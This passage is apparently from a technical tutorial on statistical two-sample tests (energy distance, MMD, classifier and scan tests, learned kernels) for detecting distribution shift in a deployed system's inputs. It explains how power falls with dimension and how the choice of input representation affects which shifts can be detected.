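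Ramdas and colleagues proved that when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, no test that has to work for every possible direction of the shift can do better than the energy test.

The number of coordinates matters less if most of them barely vary. When variances differ or coordinates are correlated, the sum of the squared entries of the covariance matrix replaces d in the formula. Suppose an input has 1,000 uncorrelated coordinates, ten with variance 1 and the rest with variance 0.01. The sum is 10.1, so the power to detect a shift of 0.2 in one of the ten is about 89%, as with ten dimensions. If the tester first standardizes every coordinate, as Zech and Aslan recommend, the sum rises to 1,000 and the power falls to 12%. But if one of the other 990 coordinates shifts by 0.2 standard deviations, standardizing raises the power from about 5% to 12%.

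### Can a different kernel width help?

Reddi and colleagues repeated their simulations with kernel widths from far below the median distance to far above it. Power fell with dimension at every width. The median rule did best for normal distributions with different means. Much larger widths did better for Laplace distributions, which have sharper peaks and heavier tails, when used with a matching kernel.

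They also calculate that MMD² becomes exponentially small if the kernel width γ is too small. Again, the drop in MMD² exaggerates the loss of power. In the example with 1,000 dimensions, the median rule gives γ² = 2,000. Reducing γ² to 100 makes MMD² about six million times smaller, but its random variation shrinks almost as much, so the power only falls from about 12% to 9%. At γ² = 20, the power falls to about 5%, which is the same as the false alarm rate.

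For a difference in means, Yan and Zhang show that the choice of kernel and width doesn't affect power in the limit, as long as γ² stays proportional to d. But if the means and the total variance are the same and only the correlations differ, a narrower Gaussian kernel has more power. With γ² equal to half the median squared distance, its signal-to-noise ratio is four times that of the energy test, which has no width to adjust. The energy test therefore needs about four times as many inputs to detect the same change. A tester who expects changes in correlations should choose a width somewhat below the median, which loses little power if the means change instead.

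### Why all the distances become alike

In high dimensions, an energy test can have little power to detect even a large difference between P and Q if their means are equal. This happens because distances between points *concentrate*, meaning that they vary less relative to their size as the number of dimensions d grows.

If the d coordinates are independent with variance 1, the squared distance between two inputs has a mean of 2d and a standard deviation of √(8d). The distance itself is about √(2d), and its standard deviation is about 1 for any d. With 10 dimensions, a typical distance is 4.4 plus or minus 1. With 10,000 dimensions, it is 141 plus or minus 1, so the closest and most distant pairs are almost equally far apart.

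Over such a narrow range, any smooth function of the squared distance is nearly a straight line. With many dimensions, the ordinary energy test and MMD therefore compare little more than the means. A test with a very wide Gaussian kernel does the same in any number of dimensions.

They can also detect a change in total variance, because distances within P, within Q and between them then concentrate around three different values. Let ν² be the squared difference between the means, averaged over the coordinates, and let σ₁² and σ₂² be the average variances under P and Q. If the coordinates are not too strongly dependent, the energy distance divided by √d approaches

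2√(ν² + σ₁² + σ₂²) − √2·σ₁ − √2·σ₂.

*On High-Dimensional Change-Point Detection Based on Pairwise Distances* (2025) notes that this limit is positive only if ν² > 0 or σ₁² ≠ σ₂². Chakraborty and Zhang established the underlying result in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019). *High-dimensional Change-point Detection Using Generalized Homogeneity Metrics* (2021) describes a test based on this distance as having only trivial power when the means and total variances agree, meaning that it rejects no more often than it would if P = Q.

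Small changes in variance are hard to detect too. Suppose there are 500 independent coordinates and their standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.05. The average distance within the reference sample is about 31.62, and within the deployment sample about 33.20. The average distance between the samples is about 32.42, nearly halfway between them. In the energy statistic 2A − B − C, these almost cancel:

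2 × 32.423 − 31.623 − 33.204 ≈ 0.019.

With 70 inputs in one sample and 30 in the other, chance alone moves the statistic by about 0.05. Yet the two within-sample averages, B and C, differ by 1.58, far more than chance would produce. In *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, Zhu and Shao (2019) simulated a similar change with correlated coordinates and the same sample sizes. The energy test and MMD had very little power, while two tests designed for changes in scale detected it reliably. A tester who has already computed B and C can compare them directly and calibrate the comparison with the same shuffles.

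The cancellation is worse if some variances rise and others fall. Langmore (2025), in *Moment Expansions of the Energy Distance*, calculates what the energy distance measures when P and Q are close together and nearly the same in every direction. If Δ is the difference between their covariance matrices, the contribution of Δ is proportional to

2 × (sum of its squared entries) + (sum of its diagonal entries)².

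With 1,000 coordinates, raising every variance by 0.01 gives 0.2 + 100 = 100.2. Raising half the variances by 0.01 and lowering the other half by 0.01 gives 0.2 + 0 = 0.2, about 1/500 as much.

As the number of dimensions grows, a change in the variance of a single coordinate becomes harder to detect even faster than a shift in its mean. Reddi and colleagues gave one coordinate a variance of 4 under P and 1 under Q, and left the rest the same. MMD² then falls as 1/d², so the sample size has to grow as d^1.5 to keep the same power. With 1,000 inputs in each sample and the median rule, the power is about 70% with 100 dimensions and 6% with 1,000. A test on that coordinate alone would almost never miss the change.

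### Changes in shape

Suppose every coordinate is a standard normal variable under P, and is either −1 or 1 with equal probability under Q. A histogram of one coordinate would make the difference obvious. But both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1, so the average squared distance is 2 per coordinate within P, within Q and between them. Zhu and Shao tested this change with 500 dimensions. Of the distance and kernel tests they compared, the only one with power used the *L¹ distance*.

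The L¹ distance adds up the absolute differences between coordinates without squaring them. The energy distance built from it is the sum of the one-variable energy distances of all the coordinates. In this example each coordinate contributes

2 × 1.167 − 1.128 − 1 ≈ 0.205,

so 500 coordinates contribute about 102. In low dimensions, the ordinary distance has the advantage because it can detect changes in dependence, which the L¹ version misses completely. With many dimensions, Zhu and Shao's results favour L¹.

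*High-dimensional two-sample testing* (2026) gives a similar example. The power of one of its tests based on ordinary distances stayed near the significance level, even though every coordinate has a different distribution in the two samples and each added dimension might therefore be expected to raise power. This result led to an L¹ version of the test in that paper too.

Zhang and Feng (2026), in *High-Dimensional Two-Sample Inference via Marginal Likelihood-Ratio Rank Statistics*, compared 14 tests on samples of 150 and 200 inputs, each with 200 coordinates. They gave between 1 and 200 of the coordinates heavier tails but kept the means and variances the same. The energy test and MMD rejected about 5% of the time, however many coordinates were changed. Tests that compared the coordinates one at a time and combined the results did much better.

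### How many inputs would make such changes visible?

Zhu and Shao give precise conditions for permutation tests with a Gaussian kernel, a Laplace kernel or the ordinary energy distance. The number of dimensions d grows without limit, while the sample sizes n and m stay fixed or grow much more slowly:

- Power tends to 100% if the squared mean differences, averaged over the coordinates, do not vanish, or if the average variance differs between P and Q. With fixed samples, this also requires enough inputs for the shuffles to produce a small p-value.
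- If the sum of the squared mean differences and the difference in total variance are both much smaller than √(d/(nm)), power is at most the level when the samples grow. With fixed samples, some power can remain.
- With fixed samples, that remaining power also disappears if the sum of the squared differences between the covariances is much smaller than d.

These results apply to very small samples. When the samples grow, the proof requires n × m to be much smaller than d, so 1,000 inputs in each sample would require far more than a million dimensions. A team monitoring traffic will usually have more data per dimension than that.

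Yan and Zhang cover larger samples. They let the total number of inputs N grow together with d and work out which differences the test can detect. The last column applies their growth rates to inputs described by 4,096 numbers:

| If N grows more slowly than | The test mainly detects differences in | This rate at d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| √d | means and total variance | 64 |
| d^1.5 | means, variances and correlations | about 262,000 |
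| d^3.5 | the first four moments, including skewness and heaviness of tails | about 4.4 trillion |

These are growth rates with unknown constants, so the last column gives orders of magnitude rather than exact cut-offs. The theory also assumes that no common factor drives most of the coordinates. If a few factors explain most of the variation, distances concentrate less and the test can detect more than the table suggests.

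The rates predicted the results of a small simulation by Yan and Zhang, which compared normal variables with Poisson variables of the same mean and variance in 50 coordinates. Poisson variables take only whole-number values, so a person could easily tell the samples apart by looking at them. MMD rejected at close to its false-alarm rate when the sample size was well below 50^1.5, or about 350, and gained power with larger samples.

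Changes in correlation fall under the middle row of the table. In another of their examples, 800 coordinates are independent under P, while under Q neighbouring coordinates have a correlation of 0.7. The KL divergence of Q from P is about 269, so an ideal test would need only one input. Their formula gives these powers at the 5% level:

| Inputs per sample | MMD with the median rule | Energy test |
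|---|---|---|
| 28 | 9% | 7% |
| 100 | 26% | 12% |
| 300 | 91% | 43% |

That change affects every coordinate, but a monitor may need to detect a change that affects only two. Suppose the pharmacy's customers ask about doses and about children as often as before, but the dose questions are now mostly about children. If the correlation between two coordinates rises from 0 to 0.9, MMD with the median rule and 1,000 inputs in each sample has a power of about 9% in 100 dimensions and 5% in 1,000 dimensions. The L¹ distance doesn't help, because each coordinate's own distribution is the same as before. A test on only those two coordinates would detect the change almost every time.

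Some differences in dependence involve all the coordinates together. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) tests kernels on two distributions with the same mean that occupy different corners of a cube in a checkerboard pattern. With 16 dimensions, each distribution is spread over 32,768 corners, and no kernel in the comparison could distinguish two samples of 100 points. As the dimension grew, the kernels closest to comparing means lost power first.

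### When more dimensions help

If every coordinate shifts by the same small amount c, the squared length of the whole shift is dc². Putting this into the earlier ratio gives nc²√(d/8), which now grows with the number of dimensions. With c = 0.03, 1,000 inputs in each sample and a level of 5%, the squared difference between the sample averages gives:

| Dimensions | Power without knowing the direction | Power if the direction is known |
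|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 17% |
| 10 | 24% | 68% |
| 100 | 86% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Each new coordinate adds evidence as well as noise, as in the simulation with the centre at (1, 1, …, 1). The KL divergence grows in proportion to d, so the test that uses the known direction also gains power.

Energy tests can have high power on real data with hundreds of dimensions. Zhang and Feng reanalysed voice recordings from 188 people with Parkinson's disease and 64 people without it, using 550 acoustic measurements per person. They repeatedly drew 16 people from each group and ran 14 tests on each draw. The energy test rejected the null hypothesis in 83% of the draws, more often than any other test, and in 99.9% when they drew 32 people per group. Among Zhang and Feng's own tests, the ones that added up evidence over all the measurements rejected more often than the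 ones that used only the largest difference, which suggests that many measurements differed a little between the groups.

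## What classifiers gain in high dimensions and what no test can avoid

A classifier can learn to ignore coordinates that have not changed, so it might escape the loss of power that affects energy tests. Weisser and Williams tested this on two artificial problems with up to ten coordinates and 10,000 events per sample. In the first, every coordinate follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 in one sample and 0.95 in the other. In the second, every coordinate is an angle θ with a density proportional to sin²(5θ), except that one angle in the second sample follows sin²(6θ).

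They compared a binned χ² test with neural networks, support vector machines and boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees. On the bell curves, adding coordinates quickly reduced the binned test's power but affected the classifiers' power much less. They conclude that the two approaches are comparable up to about three coordinates and classifiers are far better beyond that.

The bell-curve example is weaker evidence for classifiers than it appears, because the two distributions become easier to tell apart as coordinates are added. Each coordinate adds about 0.0025 to the KL divergence, so ten coordinates supply ten times as much evidence as one. A test designed to compare the overall spread would find a difference of about 5 standard deviations with one coordinate and 16 with ten. The classifiers kept their power while the evidence grew, which is a much weaker result than keeping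 it on a fair series of alternatives, where the total KL divergence stays fixed.

The binned test was also the only traditional test in the experiment. By a rough calculation, the energy statistic would be about 4 standard deviations above its null average with one coordinate and about 14 with ten. An energy test would therefore probably have done very well, so the experiment shows only that classifiers outperform binned tests in several dimensions. It doesn't show that they outperform distance-based tests.

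The oscillating density is a fairer problem, since only one angle changes and the KL divergence stays the same as more angles are added. The change is also large. If the angles cover a full circle, the total variation distance is about 0.41, and an ideal classifier would be right 70% of the time. Boosted trees did well on this problem, while neural networks and support vector machines did poorly, at least with the settings Weisser and Williams tried. On the bell curves, the order was reversed. Decision trees split the data on one coordinate at a time, which suits a change in one angle but not a bell curve that narrows equally in all directions.

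On the bell curves, a χ² test on a single number, each event's distance from the origin, beat every classifier. The same happened in the particle search, where physicists know which combination of the eight measured quantities gives the new particle's mass. Someone who knows what form the difference takes does not need to use data to learn it.

### Linear classifiers and a shifted mean

The Gaussian example from the discussion of energy tests, with 1,000 inputs per sample and a shift of 0.2 in one coordinate, shows what learning costs. Suppose the classifier is *Fisher's linear discriminant*, which here amounts to weighting each coordinate by the difference between the two training averages. With 1,000 coordinates, the test goes like this:

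1. Train on 500 inputs from each sample. The estimated difference in each coordinate has a random error with a standard deviation of √(2/500), or about 0.063.
2. Together, the errors in 1,000 coordinates form a vector of length 2.0, ten times as long as the real shift.
3. The learned direction is therefore mostly noise. The classifier's true accuracy is about 50.4%, although an ideal classifier would reach 54.0%.
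4. Measure accuracy on the other 500 inputs from each sample. Chance alone moves this figure by about 1.6 percentage points, so an advantage of 0.4 points rarely shows.

The table compares the result with the test on squared differences between averages, which stood in for the energy test:

| Dimensions | True accuracy of the learned classifier | Power of the accuracy test | Power of the squared-difference test |
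|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.2% | 20% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 50.4% | 8% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 50.1% | 6% | 7% |

So this classifier does worse than the energy test. Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two-sample testing*, worked out by how much. They compared it with the *minimax* power, which is the highest power any test can guarantee when the shift has a known length but could point in any direction. For two equal samples of n inputs, uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1 and a weak shift of length δ, the minimax power at level α is about

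Φ(−z_α + nδ²/√(8d)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z_α is 1.645 at the 5% level. The accuracy test has the same formula with the second term multiplied by 1/√π, or 0.564. Holding out half the data accounts for a factor of 0.71, and reducing each score to right or wrong accounts for a factor of 0.80.

So the accuracy test needs about 1.77 times as much data, much less than the factor of 6.3 that Rosenblatt and colleagues calculated for large samples. Kim and colleagues let the number of dimensions grow in proportion to the sample size, while the shift shrinks so that the ideal classifier's accuracy approaches 50%. They also assume that both datasets are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix, that the variance is neither very large nor close to zero in any direction, and that the classifier is given the covariance matrix.

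Kim and colleagues relax some of these assumptions. A *naive Bayes* classifier, which estimates each coordinate's variance and ignores correlations, loses the same factor against the corresponding test on averages. The accuracy test's formula also carries over to a family of heavier-tailed distributions, where accuracy tests become relatively more efficient. The theorem does not give a guarantee that holds uniformly over all distributions satisfying its assumptions, though Kim and colleagues note that nearly every published result on high-dimensional two-sample tests has this gap.

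A constant factor matters in practice, but the required sample size grows as √d, as it does for the energy test.

This growth is still slower than good prediction requires. With 1,000 dimensions, the accuracy test reaches 80% power with about 10,000 inputs per sample, when the classifier's accuracy is only about 51.2%, which would be useless for sorting individual messages. To get near the ideal 54%, the training noise would have to be well below 0.2 in length, which takes far more than 50,000 training inputs per sample.

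Ramdas and colleagues showed that even a cleverer classifier cannot remove the √d when the direction of the shift is completely unknown. Zhang (2026), in *Multiplicity, Selection, and Modern Statistical Inference*, gives a short argument. Suppose the direction is drawn at random from all directions. If the likelihood ratio between this mixture of shifts and no shift is close to 1 for nearly all data sets, the data are about equally probable either way, and no procedure can tell the difference.

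By the same argument, no test of level α can have an average power above α + √(α(1 − α)v), where v is the variance of the likelihood ratio when P = Q. In the Gaussian example, v is about 0.22 with 1,000 dimensions and 0.02 with 10,000, so any test at the 5% level, including a neural network, has an average power of at most 15% in the first case and 8% in the second. The squared-difference test already reaches 12% and 7%.

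*Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) also proves that, for each of several wider classes of distributions, there is some classifier whose accuracy test needs close to the smallest possible sample. The proof only establishes that such a classifier exists, so the one a team trains may need a larger sample.

### A shift in one coordinate or in all of them

The √d penalty applies when nothing is known about the direction of the shift. If the tester suspects that only a few coordinates have changed, she can compare the samples one coordinate at a time. This *scan* runs d tests and rejects if the smallest p-value is at most α/d. This *Bonferroni correction* keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below α, even if the coordinates are correlated.

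In the Gaussian example, the shift moves the difference between the two averages by √(n/2) × 0.2, or 4.47 standard deviations, in one coordinate. A scan of all 1,000 coordinates that looks only for increases has a threshold of 3.89 standard deviations, which the shifted coordinate exceeds with a probability of 72%. If a shift of the same Euclidean length were spread evenly over all 1,000 coordinates, each would move by only 0.14 standard deviations, and hardly any would come near the threshold.

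| Dimensions | Scan, shift in one coordinate | Scan, shift spread evenly | Squared-difference test, either shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88% | 20% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 72% | 8% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 52% | 6% | 7% |

The figures for a single shifted coordinate leave out accidental rejections in the other coordinates, which would add at most about three percentage points. A scan that also tests for decreases has a power of about 84%, 66% and 46%. The squared-difference test has the same power in both cases because its power depends only on the length of the shift.

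The scan loses power slowly because its threshold grows only as √(2 log d). To reach 80% power, it needs about 850 inputs per sample with 100 dimensions and 1,400 with 10,000, whereas the squared-difference test needs 2,000 and 18,000. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) compares how large a shift each kind of test requires when only one of many coordinates has shifted. A sum-of-squares test requires a shift of the order of d^(1/4) standard deviations, and a scan requires about √(2 log d). With a million coordinates, these are about 32 and 5.3 standard deviations.

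When only one coordinate shifts, no test does much better than the scan. Zhang proves that if the shifted coordinate is chosen at random and its shift stays below √(2 log d) by a fixed proportion, the power of every test falls to its significance level as d grows. The largest of the unchanged coordinates then tends to exceed the shifted one.

Many real shifts fall between these extremes. In Zhang's simulations, a scan detected three shifts of 3 standard deviations 48% of the time, compared with 21% for a sum-of-squares test. With 250 shifts of half a standard deviation, the scan's power was 10% and the sum-of-squares test's was 57%. The sum-of-squares test also had more power with 30 shifts of 2 standard deviations, at 96% compared with 61% for the scan.

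Arias-Castro and colleagues find that, as d grows, sums of squares are essentially optimal if more than about √d coordinates shift, and scans are if fewer than about d^(1/4) do. With 10,000 coordinates, this suggests a scan for up to about ten shifted coordinates and a sum of squares for more than about a hundred, although asymptotic results are only a rough guide at any particular d.

When between ten and a hundred coordinates shift, counting moderately large differences can help. Suppose 50 of 10,000 coordinates shift by 2 standard deviations. Chance alone produces about 13.5 coordinates above 3 standard deviations, and the shift raises the expected count to about 21. A test based on this count has nearly 60% power, compared with 36% for the scan and 41% for the sum of squares. *Higher criticism*, a method that goes back to the statistician John Tukey, compares such counts with their expected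 values at many thresholds, so the tester does not have to guess the right one. According to *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, it attains the best possible detection boundary in this setting, while the maximum test falls short for part of the range. Trying many thresholds also has a drawback, because the largest of many chance fluctuations is larger than a typical one.

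A scan can also cover combinations of coordinates, such as pairs. In the pharmacy example where the correlation between "asks about a dose" and "asks about a child" rose from 0 to 0.9, an MMD test on 1,000 dimensions had a power of about 5%. A two-sided scan over all 499,500 pairs would need a difference of about 5.3 standard deviations to reject. This change is more than 30 standard deviations, so the scan would detect it almost every time. But the team has to decide in advance to include pairs, because a scan over single coordinates would miss this change however much data they collected.

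### Janssen's limit on every test

The trade-off between sparse and spread-out shifts is a case of a more general theorem. Janssen (2000) proved in *Global power functions of goodness of fit tests* that, for shifts of limited size, any test has power well above its level in only a finite number of directions. A direction here is a way the density can change, so even a single variable has infinitely many. Its density can tilt, bulge in the middle or ripple at any frequency.

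Let K be the size of a shift, measured so that the most powerful one-sided test against it has a power of Φ(K − z_α). K grows with the square root of the sample size. For any set of mutually orthogonal directions, Janssen's bound is

Σ (power − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(e^(K²) − 1),

where each term uses the largest deviation of power from α for shifts up to size K in that direction.

The proof expresses a test's gain in power against a particular shift as the covariance between the test's result and the shift's likelihood ratio. The result is 1 if the test rejects and 0 otherwise, so its variance under the null hypothesis is α(1 − α). Likelihood ratios for orthogonal directions are uncorrelated, and one variable with limited variance cannot be strongly correlated with many uncorrelated others. A test can therefore have high power in only a few directions, and spreading its power over many leaves little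 in each.

At the 5% level, the bound gives:

| Size of the shift, K | Power of the ideal test | Most orthogonal directions in which any test can reach 15% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 8 |
| 2 | 64% | 254 |
| 3 | 91% | about 38,000 |
| 4.47 | 99.8% | about 2.3 billion |

The last row uses the same shift size as the Gaussian example. With 10,000 coordinates, a limit of 2.3 billion directions has no effect, and the scan has 52% power in each of the 10,000 coordinate directions. Janssen's theorem is therefore informative about weak shifts, which an ideal test would detect only some of the time, but much less informative about strong ones.

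Janssen's theorem is about goodness-of-fit tests, but it also limits two-sample tests, because testing with only a sample from P is no easier than testing when P is known.

This is compatible with the proofs that energy tests and some classifier tests are *consistent*, meaning that their power against any fixed alternative tends to 100% as the samples grow. Suppose a ripple in the density has K = 2 with 1,000 inputs, and a general-purpose test detects it only 6% of the time. With 16,000 inputs, the same ripple has K = 8, and with enough data a consistent test will detect it. But at 16,000 inputs other, weaker ripples have K = 2, and the theorem applies to those too. Janssen's theorem covers the monitoring team's situation, because the team has one sample size and does not know the alternative.

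The theorem still allows one test to be better than another for a particular application. Janssen recommends finding out which directions a test favours and choosing a test whose favoured directions matter in the application. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for instance, is roughly speaking most sensitive to a change in the median, which may not be what the tester cares about. Janssen (2003), in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, points out that no adaptive test, meaning one that adjusts to the data, is superior overall, and that the shift needed by the best test for d directions at once grows as d^(1/4). This is the same penalty as in the minimax formula, which divides the squared length of the shift by √d, because d^(1/4) is the square root of √d.

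### Choosing a classifier means choosing alternatives

Every learning method finds some patterns sooner than others. This tendency, its *inductive bias*, determines which alternatives a classifier test can detect with a given amount of data. Suppose two testers in the Gaussian example differ only in their classifier. Both train on 500 inputs per sample and compare average scores on the other 500. One uses the linear discriminant, which gives every coordinate a weight, and the other uses a classifier that keeps only the coordinate with the largest increase in the training data.

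| Dimensions | One coordinate kept, shift in one coordinate | One coordinate kept, shift spread evenly | All coordinates weighted, either shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 9% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 6% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 5% | 6% |

With 1,000 dimensions, the classifier that keeps one coordinate has about five times the power of the linear discriminant if the shift is in a single coordinate, but it is close to useless if the shift is spread across many. Both classifiers "learn from the data which variables matter", but the one-coordinate classifier gets its extra power from assuming that only one variable does.

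A neural network's bias is harder to identify, because nobody states it explicitly. Khurana, Cheng and Cloninger (2024), in *Training Guarantees of Neural Network Classification Two-Sample Tests by Kernel Analysis*, study it for short training runs, during which a network behaves approximately like a kernel method. The kernel depends on the network's design and starting weights, and it determines a series of basic patterns that the network learns at different speeds. The test detects a difference between P and Q early in training if the difference lies mainly along the patterns learned fastest.

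In many cases the fast patterns are broad and smooth, and the slow ones oscillate. A smooth difference therefore shows up after little training, while a finely rippled one takes longer training or a larger network. This may partly explain why the neural networks did so badly on Weisser and Williams's oscillating density, though Weisser and Williams attribute it to the settings they chose. Longer training does not always help, because the approximation behind the theory gets worse with time and a large network can eventually separate two samples from the same distribution. Khurana and colleagues describe the choice of training time and network size as a trade-off that depends on how hard the difference is to find.

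A classifier's advantage in high dimensions depends on an assumption about the form of the shift. That assumption can be very good, because real changes in traffic rarely follow random directions in a space of 10,000 coordinates and usually involve new topics, languages or software. A language model that has already learned to represent such things can separate messages about drug doses from messages about opening hours with very few examples. The minimax bound does not apply in that case, because the direction of the shift is no longer completely unknown. The same model may need a very large sample to detect a change it represents badly, such as a shift in the spacing between characters.

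Kim and colleagues give practical advice that they say they cannot prove in general. If data are scarce and the tester can state a meaningful alternative, they recommend a statistic designed for it. If data are plentiful and highly structured, as with photographs, and nobody can say in advance how the samples might differ, they recommend a flexible classifier. They do prove that if a classifier's true accuracy stays above 50% by a fixed margin as the samples grow, the test's power tends to 100%, whatever the number of dimensions. However, it can be difficult to train a classifier that exceeds 50% with the data available.

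A team that has two plausible forms of shift in mind can also split the significance level between a test for each. With 1,000 dimensions, running the scan and the squared-difference test at 2.5% each lowers the scan's chance of detecting a single shifted coordinate from 72% to 66%. In return for this small loss, the team keeps some power against spread-out shifts. Adding a third or fourth test reduces power only a little more, provided that the team fixes the list of tests before it looks at the deployment sample.

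## Choosing a lower-dimensional representation of the inputs

Even a 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph has 3,072 coordinates, and a prompt must be converted into numbers before it can be tested. Testers therefore rarely compare raw inputs. They first apply a *representation*, a function φ that turns each input x into a shorter list of numbers φ(x), and then run the two-sample test on those lists. They have to choose φ without being certain which changes in the inputs will show up in φ(x).

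### What reduction costs and what it can gain

No representation φ can increase the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Any event defined on φ(x), such as "the first number exceeds 3", corresponds to a set of inputs x, and the raw inputs usually allow many more events. Reducing the inputs can therefore only shrink the largest difference or leave it the same, and this is also true of the KL divergence. A tester who knew both distributions would never gain anything by reducing the inputs.

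If φ discards a shift completely, φ(x) has the same distribution in both samples, and no sample size will reveal the shift. Suppose the pharmacy puts the same 600 tokens of instructions before every customer's message (a token is a word or part of a word), and a monitor passes the whole text to an encoder that reads only the first 512 tokens. Every input then gets the same representation. If customers stopped asking about opening hours and asked only about poisons, the total variation distance between the old and new inputs would be 1, but the permutation test would still give a p-value of 1 every week.

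Practical tests can gain from reduction because they lose power to coordinates that have not changed. Suppose customers can also send photographs of 10,000 pixels. Each pixel varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and photographs of pills contain a faint pattern that raises or lowers every pixel by 0.05. The share of pill photographs rises from 10% to 15%, with 1,000 photographs in each sample. At the 5% level:

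| What the test compares | Total variation distance | Power |
|---|---|---|
| The average photographs, over all 10,000 pixels | 0.049 | about 8% |
| The shares of photographs that a classifier labels "pill" | 0.049 | about 91% |

The classifier has learned the pattern from older, labelled photographs and is right 99.4% of the time. It replaces 10,000 numbers with a single yes or no, yet the distance between P and Q stays the same, because "labelled as a pill" happens to be the event on which they differ most. If the customers had started photographing prescriptions instead of shopfronts, the proportion of yes answers might not have changed.

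### Random projections and principal components

A *random projection* multiplies the input by a matrix of random numbers to give, say, 32 weighted sums of the original coordinates. It needs no training or assumptions about the form of the shift, but it keeps only a small part of most shifts. If all d coordinates have equal variance, k random directions keep on average a share k/d of the squared length of a shift in the mean. In the Gaussian example with 1,000 dimensions, 1,000 inputs per sample and a shift of 0.2, projecting onto 32 random directions lowers the power from about 12% to 6%, because the projection removes the shift faster than it removes noise. Random projections are therefore mainly a way to save computation. They work best when the shift is large or when a few underlying factors drive most of the coordinates.

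*Principal component analysis* picks the directions in which the inputs vary most, so using it assumes that the shift lies along them. In the earlier example, ten of 1,000 coordinates have variance 1 and the rest have variance 0.01. Keeping the ten largest components gives a power of 89% against a shift of 0.2 in one of them, but the power against any shift in the other 990 is 5% at every sample size. An energy test on the original coordinates has almost as much power against the shift in one of the ten, because the other 990 add little to the random variation of the distances. It also keeps a small chance of detecting a shift in the other 990.

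An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses an input into a short list of numbers and then approximately reconstructs the input from those numbers. It can capture curved patterns that principal components miss, but like them, it may lose a change that matters little for reconstruction, such as a small mark in the corner of a photograph.

### Embeddings, hidden states and output probabilities

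An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a trained model computes for an input, usually so that similar inputs get similar lists. A tester can take embeddings from a separate model, such as a general text encoder, but this assumes that the encoder's training made it sensitive to the differences between the deployment inputs and the evaluation data. An encoder trained to match questions with answers will probably place questions about doses far from questions about opening hours, but may give almost the same embedding to "open sunday??" and "Are you open on Sunday?".

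The tester can also use the system's *hidden states*, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. They respond to whatever the system has learned to use, and they require no extra computation. A language model produces a list of these numbers for every token (4,096 per token in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3), so the tester still has to pick one token or average over all of them. However, a monitor that uses hidden states can miss the same differences between inputs that the system misses. If the system treats a child's dose and an adult's dose as the same question, its hidden states may barely differ between them, so the monitor may not detect the change even though the system's answers have become dangerous.

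The shortest representation is the output itself, for example a classifier's probability for each category. It suits label shift particularly well, for a reason that Rabanser and colleagues take from a 2018 paper by Lipton and two co-authors. Because label shift leaves the inputs within each category unchanged, the classifier's error rates there stay the same too. Suppose it labels 90% of dose questions and 5% of other questions as "dose". If the true share of dose questions is s, the share of "dose" labels is

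0.9s + 0.05(1 − s).

The share of inputs labelled "dose" is 13.5% when s is 10% and 47.5% when s is 50%. Any change in s changes this share, even though the classifier makes mistakes. The argument fails only if the classifier labels the same share of both groups as "dose", such as 30% of each. With more than two categories, the argument holds if the confusion matrix, the table of error rates, has an inverse.

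The classifier's labels can miss a shift within a category. Suppose dose questions remain 10% of the inputs but change from being all about adults to all about children, and nothing else changes. The total variation distance between the raw input distributions is then 0.1, but the distance between the label distributions is zero if the classifier recognises both kinds of question equally well.

Whatever the representation, the reference sample must exclude the inputs used to train it. Classifiers tend to be more confident on their training data than on new data, so a test comparing output probabilities would reject even if P = Q. Rabanser and colleagues avoided this by fitting each representation on a training set and comparing two other sets.

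### Kernels trained for the test

A tester can also learn the representation from the two samples themselves. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, do this for MMD. They put a neural network φ inside the kernel:

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y).

Here κ is a simple kernel, such as a Gaussian, on the learned features, q is another on the raw inputs, and ε is a small positive number. The test has three steps:

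1. Split both samples into a training half and a test half.
2. On the training halves, adjust φ and the kernel widths to make an estimate of J = MMD²/σ as large as possible, where σ measures how much the estimated MMD² varies between samples when P ≠ Q.
3. Fix the kernel, compute MMD² on the test halves, and shuffle the labels there to get a p-value.

Step 2 uses the ratio because it governs power. With n inputs per sample, the power is approximately

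Φ(√n · J − r/(√n · σ)),

where r is the rejection threshold for n times the estimated MMD². For reasonably large n, the first term dominates. Maximising MMD² alone would reward a network for multiplying the kernel by ten, which changes nothing about the test. Liu and colleagues proved that, as the training data grow, this procedure finds the kernel with the highest ratio among those the tester allows.

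Their main illustration has two variables and nine clusters of points. The clusters have the same centres in both distributions, but each cluster is round under P and stretched in its own direction under Q. A Gaussian kernel has the same shape everywhere, so no single width suits all nine clusters. A learned kernel can take a different shape in each one, and it gave the test higher power in their simulations.

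A classifier test on average logits is a special case of an MMD test. If f(x) is the logit and the kernel is f(x)f(y), the MMD equals the difference between the two average logits. But the classifier test fixes its whole rule on the training half and can only apply it to the test half. With a deep kernel, training fixes only the features, and computing the MMD on the test half still selects the combination of them that best separates the samples. Liu and colleagues report that the deep kernel worked better in their experiments, and that training it to maximize the ratio J worked better than training it to classify well.

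The ε in the formula keeps some weight on the raw inputs, so a shift that φ discards still adds a little to the MMD, and a large enough sample would reveal it. At realistic sample sizes this gives little protection, because a Gaussian kernel on thousands of raw coordinates has little power.

Training a kernel also uses half the data, which favours a ready-made embedding when deployment inputs are scarce. Liu and colleagues say that features from another task can work quite well, but that it is hard to know in advance whether they suit the difference between P and Q. A team that trains a kernel one month and reuses it later has the same problem, because the next month's shift may be different.

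### The comparison in *Failing Loudly*

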